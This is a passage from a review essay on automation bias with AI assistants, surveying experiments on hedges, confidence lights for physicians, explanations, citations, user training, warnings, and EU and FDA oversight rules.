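Wrong answers without hedges lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points compared with having no AI. When some answers had first-person hedges, the loss was about 17 points, and people did no worse when the AI was right. Overall accuracy improved significantly with first-person hedges but not with impersonal ones. However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better.

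People who saw AI answers with first-person hedges still did no better overall than people without AI, which is unsurprising because the AI was right only half the time.

First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong, people who saw these hedges were right 52 percent of the time if the answer had a hedge and 44 percent if it didn't, compared with 33 percent for people who never saw a hedge. For people who saw impersonal hedges, the figures were 48 percent with a hedge and 33 percent without one, so any extra caution seems to have been limited to the hedged answers.

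This caution lowered accuracy when the answer was right. With impersonal hedges, people were right on 83 percent of the questions where a correct answer was hedged, compared with 95 percent where it was not. If people behaved the same way when hedges tracked the truth, hedging all the wrong answers and none of the right ones would give an overall accuracy of about 71 percent. Hedging all the right answers and none of the wrong ones would give 58 percent. This rough estimate from an exploratory analysis suggests that where the hedges appear matters a good deal.

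In the first-person group, participants reported checking 34 percent of answers with a hedge through their own internet search, compared with 23 percent of those without. Expressed uncertainty had only a slight effect in Biswas and Lin's chat logs, which don't include such searches.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. That reluctance is reasonable for a system that is wrong half the time. With a more accurate system, frequent hedges could discourage people from taking useful advice.

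### A traffic light for physicians

A developer can have several models rate one model's advice instead of relying on that model's confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

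Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of three models' confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that gave the recommendations also helped rate them.

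Under the registered plan, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent. Physicians who saw the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the three cases with faulty advice was about 15 points.

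This is good evidence that the two cues together helped in these conditions, but we can't tell from the trial which one was responsible, because the same physicians saw both. The accuracy figure may have made them more careful with every recommendation, as a disclaimer might, by reminding them that ChatGPT makes mistakes, while the light may have drawn their attention to the faulty ones. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group that saw only the accuracy figure and another that saw only the light.

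It matters which cue worked because the light is much more expensive to run and can be wrong. A missing red light could cause an omission error, just as a missing CAD mark can. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 wrong recommendations, and physicians without a light catch 20 of them. With the light, they catch 80 percent of the errors it marks red but only 10 percent of the rest. If it marks 40 of the 50 red, they catch 33 errors. If it marks only 15 red, they catch about 15 or 16, fewer than without it.

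No group in the trial saw misleading lights, so it doesn't show how far physicians would follow a green light on bad advice. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. GPT-5.1 may rate its own mistakes highly, and Ding's results suggest that models from other companies will sometimes make the same mistakes. A harder test would use ChatGPT's own mistakes, including some that all three models rated as correct.

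## Do explanations, sources and easier checking help?

A low confidence score can show users which answer to doubt, but they still have to check whether it is wrong. Explanations and sources help most with this when they make mistakes quick to spot. In experiments, though, explanations have often made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and citations can raise trust even when they don't support the answer.

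### Reasons as evidence and as reassurance

Designers expected explanations to expose errors because readers could check the reasons behind a decision. For example, if a program classifies a beer review as positive and highlights "beautiful bottle" as the basis, a reader can see that those words don't describe the beer and reject the classification.

Readers who don't study an explanation may still be reassured by its presence, since an adviser who can give reasons seems to know the subject. Explanations from an LLM may be especially reassuring, because an LLM can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. Its argument also may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

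Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved people's accuracy mainly in studies where the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone judged 51 percent of hotel reviews correctly, compared with 87 percent for the AI and 75 percent for people working with the AI. On such a task, anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

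Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well, and recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered law-school admission questions. Everyone who had the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions.

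The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 89 percent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the words behind the recommendation. Explaining the recommended answer helped people on beer reviews and law-school questions when the AI was right, but hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, so they may have learned to discount its advice.

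For the law-school questions, the researchers prepared supporting arguments for wrong options as well as right ones. This part of the experiment therefore shows how people respond to persuasive reasons, but not whether they would notice an AI's mistake from its own faulty reasoning. Every group with the AI also saw its confidence, so the results can't show whether an explanation is better than a recommendation alone.

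### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. They tested this by asking 731 participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80 percent. In some versions it also drew its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

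| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a drawn route | The route reduced overreliance on 50×50 mazes but made no clear difference on 10×10 or 25×25 ones |
| A drawn route or written directions ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was lower with the drawn route; written directions did no better than a bare suggestion |
| How obvious the error was | None of the 15 people whose route turned blue after crossing a wall followed a wrong suggestion |
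| Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer | Overreliance was lower with 50 cents |
| How much reward people would give up to see an explanation | They gave up more on 25×25 mazes than on 10×10 ones, and more for a drawn route than for written directions |

These results support the idea that effort matters, but they don't show that any saving of effort is enough to reduce overreliance. Tracing a line through a 25×25 maze surely takes less work than searching it, yet drawing the route did not clearly reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but researchers could say the same about almost any explanation that failed, unless they measure effort separately. On the 10×10 mazes there was probably little overreliance to remove, because the researchers had kept only mazes that all their testers solved alone.

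The drawn routes were also ideal explanations, because whenever a suggestion was wrong, its route visibly broke a rule. An LLM's argument for a wrong answer may contain no visible flaw.

### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by saying that people weigh drawbacks and benefits, though they may not be aware of it. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a figure from a long report. Finding it without help takes 20 minutes. The assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a mistake the user misses takes 100 minutes to fix later. If the user checks and finds a mistake, they look up the figure without help.

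| What the user does | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Accepts the answer unchecked | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Finds the figure without the assistant | 20 |
| Checks an explanation that takes 15 minutes to verify | 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 17 |
| Checks a link to the exact passage, which takes 2 minutes | 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 |

With only the explanation, the user does best to accept the answer unchecked. With the link, checking is cheapest. If a check always reveals a mistake, it costs less than accepting the answer when

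time to check < error rate × (cost of a missed error − time to redo the task)

Here the limit is 0.1 × 80 = 8 minutes. If the assistant were wrong only 2 percent of the time, the limit would fall to 1.6 minutes, and even the two-minute check would not be worth making. People could therefore have good reason to check a better assistant less. But if a missed error wasted 1,000 minutes, the limit at a 2 percent error rate would be almost 20 minutes.

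People can also sensibly weigh the effort of checking against the harm an error would do and still go wrong because they misjudge how often the tool is wrong, as Aarons may have done in the New Mexico case. Making checks easier might not help someone who sees no reason to check.

### When objecting takes extra work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the data-labeling experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a suggested figure "according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that LLMs make. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

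The extra step made those participants accept more suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others. In an analysis that adjusted for differences such as age and time spent, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

Some participants may have accepted a figure to avoid the work of replacing it, while others may have looked for the right figure and found that the suggested one was correct. Beck and colleagues propose having some people judge the suggestions and others correct them, so that objecting creates no extra work for the person who objects. This would probably catch more errors, but it could also produce more false objections.

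A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, unlike the payment of 50 cents per maze. This is weak evidence against the cost-benefit account, because the bonus was small and most participants could expect not to get it.

### Explanations and sources in LLM answers

The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources together. Each of 308 Americans answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, they saw an answer from a fictitious assistant, which was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

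| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Adding an explanation made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources without an explanation made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. When the assistant gave neither, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most testers got wrong. The table can't show how many errors the assistant caused, because no group worked without it.

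Showing sources alone made people agree with fewer wrong answers. Adding an explanation undid much of that reduction, but it also made people accept more right answers. If people behaved the same way regardless of the assistant's accuracy, sources alone would give the best results only when the assistant was right less than about 57 percent of the time. With a more accurate assistant, people would do better with both sources and an explanation.

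Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Participants clicked on at least one in 26 percent of the cases where they had any. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't click, though the people who clicked may have been more careful in general. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Some may not have found the relevant fact, because the links could lead to long pages such as the CIA's profile of Brazil.

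People also became more confident when a wrong answer came with an explanation or sources. Sixty-five percent said they were likely to ask a follow-up question when the wrong answer had neither, compared with 26 percent when it had both.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, though they appeared on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. People still usually accepted these answers, although they could have found the mistake without opening a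 link.

### Citations that support nothing

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant sources. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also tested broken and invented links. In their experiment, 4,927 American adults rated AI-written search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links increased both as much as valid ones did.

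Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions. Some answers came with relevant citations, and others with citations drawn at random from those for other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations did not increase trust significantly more than one. The random citations may have been easier to spot than Li and Aral's invalid links, because hovering over one showed its web address, which could make it obvious that the source was about another subject.

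Both experiments measured stated trust, not whether people acted on false claims, but they show that a citation can reassure people who never check it. Ding and colleagues' participants checked the citations for only 10 percent of the answers that had them, and those who checked tended to trust the answer less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or become suspicious because of what they found. Another user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), found that people clicked on about 12 percent of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22 percent, and that no other assistant in the study had higher rates.

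A real link may also fail to support the sentence beside it. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) cites a 2023 audit by Liu's team of four AI search engines, in which only 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Current systems may do better.

Many answers mention evidence without linking to any. In the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9 percent of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. The logs did not preserve every source that users saw, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap.

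### What makes an answer cheap to check

Checking is quick when the user only has to compare two things, without first searching for one of them. If an assistant cites a figure from a 200-page annual report, a link to the whole report leaves the user to find the figure, while a link that opens at the right table with the row highlighted lets them check it at a glance. The user can then confirm that the report contains the figure, but not that the figure is right or that it answers their question.

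People miss some mistakes even with the evidence in front of them. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants had the table and the rules for reading it on the same screen. They caught 82 percent of suggestions with a miscopied figure and 77 percent of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those with errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. A link to the exact passage would do little to help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

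A test can check code in seconds and spare the user from reading it, but the test covers only the cases its author thought of. A program that sorts ten sample lists correctly may still fail on an unusual one.

A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language, including proofs that a program behaves correctly in all cases. The user doesn't have to follow the proof, but someone still has to check that it proves the right statement. For example, if the statement says only that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

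In a long report, even quick checks add up. Checking 60 claims at two minutes each takes two hours. A user could instead check ten at random in 20 minutes. If five of the 60 were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 61 percent of the time. Finding one would be a good reason to distrust the report, but the user would still have to find the others.

Some answers can't be checked easily. Users can follow links to confirm each statement in a summary, but they have to read the original to find out what was left out, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Someone who can't read Japanese can't compare a translation from Japanese with the original. With a forecast, or advice on whether to change jobs, users can check the facts behind it but may not learn for years whether the conclusion was right.

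## Do training, warnings and accountability help?

A lesson about automation bias reduced commission errors in a cockpit simulation, and students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy. General warnings have been less effective, as they tend to lower people's trust in an aid without helping them tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Few trials with generative assistants have randomly assigned people to training, and most of these trials tested people immediately afterwards.

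### A second crew member, a prompt and a lesson

Skitka ran another experiment with the simulated flight, in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

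Crews received one of three kinds of training. Half of them also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

| Training | Average commission errors, out of six |
|---|---|
| Crews could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| Crews must check the directives | 3.31 |
| Crews must check, and learned about automation bias and both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly reduced omission or commission errors. Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the journal version.

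The lesson helped with only one kind of error, perhaps because a directive shows a crew when to check the gauges, while nothing alerts them when the aid misses an event. The "Verify" prompt also came at the right moment, but it appeared with both right and wrong directives, so people may have stopped noticing it.

If each member of a pair independently missed 31 percent of unannounced events, both would miss the same event about 10 percent of the time, or about 0.6 of the six events. The pairs evidently missed far more than that. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and each member of a pair may have counted on the other to watch. A parallel NASA study also found automation bias in professional pilots flying in pairs, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

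The NASA report probably overstates how clear the training result was. It gives an F statistic (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of 12.80, but the published averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. The lower value is still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but it mainly reflects the gap between the first and third groups. The difference between crews who learned about the bias and crews who were only told to check could be due to chance.

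### Accountability imposed and accountability felt

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their actions. In an experiment, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable they made professional pilots, which had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

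The researchers found this second result in an unplanned analysis, and they could not assign pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots also answer to an airline and a regulator every working day, so an experimenter's demands may have added little. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports results for people who perceived themselves as accountable, so it does not show that an employer can create that feeling.

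Imposed accountability worked better with students. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors if they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other goals, such as fast responses or accurate steering, did not have the same benefit. In a thesis, Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little of the research on accountability involves automation.

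It makes sense that the effect of accountability depends on what people must justify. Students who must justify a decision have a reason to look at the gauges, but they have a reason to look away if they must justify their steering instead. An employer who holds staff accountable for how quickly they finish AI-assisted work could therefore discourage checking.

Lawyers are already accountable for the accuracy of what they file, and some still cite invented cases. The threat of a fine may still prevent some of these errors, but nobody knows how many.

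Paying people for right answers is a milder way to make accuracy matter to them. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment with feedback made people reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another test, in which the researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People scored 27 percent without AI and 9 percent with it. Payment raised the score with AI to 16 percent, so paid participants would still have done better without the model. Payment may also improve the scores of people working without AI, in which case it reduced the harm from the model by less than 7 percentage points.

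### Trials that can and cannot measure training

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in which 60 physicians in Pakistan all had training in AI, and a random half then had access to a language model. Those with access scored 71.4 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6 percent for the others. The trial could not measure the effect of training because every participant had it, although according to the abstract the result underscores "the critical need for AI education".

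The result shows that access to the model helped trained physicians, but untrained physicians might have gained just as much, or much less. Qazi's trial, which planted errors in the advice, has the same limitation. Goh's physicians, who had no such course, gained little from GPT-4, but lack of training may not be the reason. They scored much higher without the model than the physicians in Pakistan, so they had less room to improve, and they worked in another country with a different model. A trial would have to randomize both training and access to show whether training makes the model more useful.

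In one experiment that randomized a form of training, the training was associated with worse results. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave consultants a business problem on which GPT-4 was likely to mislead them. The consultants had to recommend a course of action using interview comments and financial data. According to MIT Sloan, those with GPT-4 scored 13 percentage points lower than those without it, and those who also received an overview of how to prompt it scored 24 points lower.

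Dell'Acqua explains the drop by saying that people "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. The overview taught consultants to get more out of the tool, which may have led them to use or trust it more. It didn't teach them to catch errors, so the result provides little evidence about training designed for that purpose. But it does suggest that a course in writing prompts can't replace such training.

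### A text for students and a workshop for schoolchildren

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian high school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight math puzzles, four of which were wrong.

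| | Introduction only | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 81% | 63% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 49% |

Students given the longer text followed both right and wrong advice less often, but only the fall for right advice was statistically significant. The text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But the analysis covers only 36 students, and the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in following wrong advice to a 13-point rise, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect.

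Even when students rejected a wrong solution, they chose the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases, which is not much better than guessing. Puppart and Aru also left five students out of their analysis because they clicked past the longer text in less than 30 seconds, but an employer who sends staff a similar text can't exclude those who skip it.

Puppart and Aru describe two earlier texts that did better, both used with AI systems other than LLMs. Morrill and Noetel's text, which took five minutes to read, reduced both overreliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin's text warned people that the system performed worse on unfamiliar data, and it reduced overreliance. Its readers learned when to expect mistakes, which is more useful than learning only that mistakes happen. Such a text is harder to write for a general chatbot, because its failures are less predictable.

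Longer, practical training may also work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practiced predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

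| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a complete suggested prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Used an incomplete suggested prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |

Students who attended the workshop also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better. This is the most encouraging result for training with a generative assistant, but the study was not randomized, because the school assigned whole classes according to their timetables. The analysis also leaves out 27 workshop students who missed the test and another 19 students who didn't finish it. If the absent students were less diligent than average, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

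The study also covers only part of automation bias. The incomplete prompts tended to produce vague or partial answers, which a student can recognize by rereading the question. Clerc and colleagues did not teach students to check facts against other sources or test whether they did, which users need to do when an answer is fluent but false.

Two days is also a short time, and Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies. Neither Puppart and Aru nor Skitka tested people again later. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model gives a reason to expect the effects to fade as unchecked answers keep turning out to be right.

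### Warnings and distrust

Skeptics caught more errors in the labeling experiment by Beck and colleagues, but skeptical people may differ in other ways, and encouraging skepticism has not had the same benefit. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Calls for skepticism did not improve performance and tended to lower it.

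Warnings about chatbots have mostly changed attitudes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about risks lowered people's trust in LLMs for health questions by a little under half a standard deviation, but it didn't make them more confident about when to rely on one. People who knew more about AI did become more confident in their decisions, while those who knew less, and most needed guidance, mainly lost trust. A randomized trial cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. The repeated disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment had at best a fragile benefit.

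Warnings about what to ask can make people less willing to ask risky questions without putting them off safer ones. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask riskier questions averaged about 3.1 without these materials, 2.7 with the images and 2.4 with the animation. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions didn't change.

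This approach avoids the problem of spotting errors, since people who never ask an assistant don't have to check its answers. But Ayre and colleagues measured intentions right after the lesson, and people may behave differently when they have a worrying symptom in the middle of the night. Some people who don't ask a chatbot may also get no advice.

### Practice on an assistant that makes mistakes

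Trainers could also have people practice with an assistant that is set up to make mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends simulations for clinicians that include intentionally wrong AI advice, but it doesn't test such simulations.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test, although its purpose was to study trust. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

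| | Persuaded by an assistant with a good record | Persuaded by an assistant with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people who had received only wrong advice were no more resistant to wrong advice than people who had received only right advice. A simulation that exposes trainees to errors would therefore also have to tell them afterwards which advice was wrong. Ordinary work with a chatbot usually doesn't provide that feedback.

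Feedback taught people how much to trust this assistant, but it may not have taught them to recognize a false argument. Jones and colleagues found little evidence that the LLM was less persuasive when it argued for a wrong answer, except among people who were already very confident. Learning to discount an assistant that is always wrong is also much easier than learning to catch the one answer in 50 that is wrong. If trainees see far more errors than they will encounter at work, they may then reject good advice, as Puppart and Aru's students did.

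### What regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it.

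These requirements don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products, and says lawmakers wanted technical standards to be ready first. Even then, Article 14 generally won't cover someone who uses a chatbot to draft an ordinary report.

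Awareness alone has not clearly reduced errors in any of these experiments. Skitka's lesson on automation bias comes closest, but the crews who received it were also told to check every directive. They made 0.72 fewer commission errors out of six than crews who were only told to check, a difference that could be due to chance. Skitka had no group that learned about the bias without being told to check, so the experiment did not test awareness alone.

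People can also know about the risk and take it anyway. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He wrote that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls, adding, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of an organization's policies. Their evidence comes from case studies of cars, aircraft and missile systems. Case studies can suggest what went wrong, but they can't show how many errors a standard would prevent.

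The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on whether clinicians can check the advice. Its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends telling clinicians, in plain language, how the software was developed and tested, what data it used and what patient information is missing.

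The guidance names automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, as a reason for this condition. It also states that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, and software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption. The experiments with time limits don't clearly support the claim about urgency, since neither Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit nor Rosbach's countdown made people follow more wrong advice. The rule is still reasonable, because a clinician with no time can't review anything.

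In one respect, the FDA now gives automation bias less weight. The agency uses four conditions to judge whether software merely supports a clinician. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency used to consider automation bias and the urgency of the decision under more than one of these conditions, but the 2026 revision removed that discussion from one of them.

The condition in the guidance is met if clinicians can review the advice, even if they don't. Lyell's students often followed false alarms even though they had a drug reference available. The FDA notes that developers may in some cases need to run usability tests to show that they meet the condition. Including some wrong recommendations in these tests, and counting how many the clinicians catch, would measure the problem the condition is meant to prevent.
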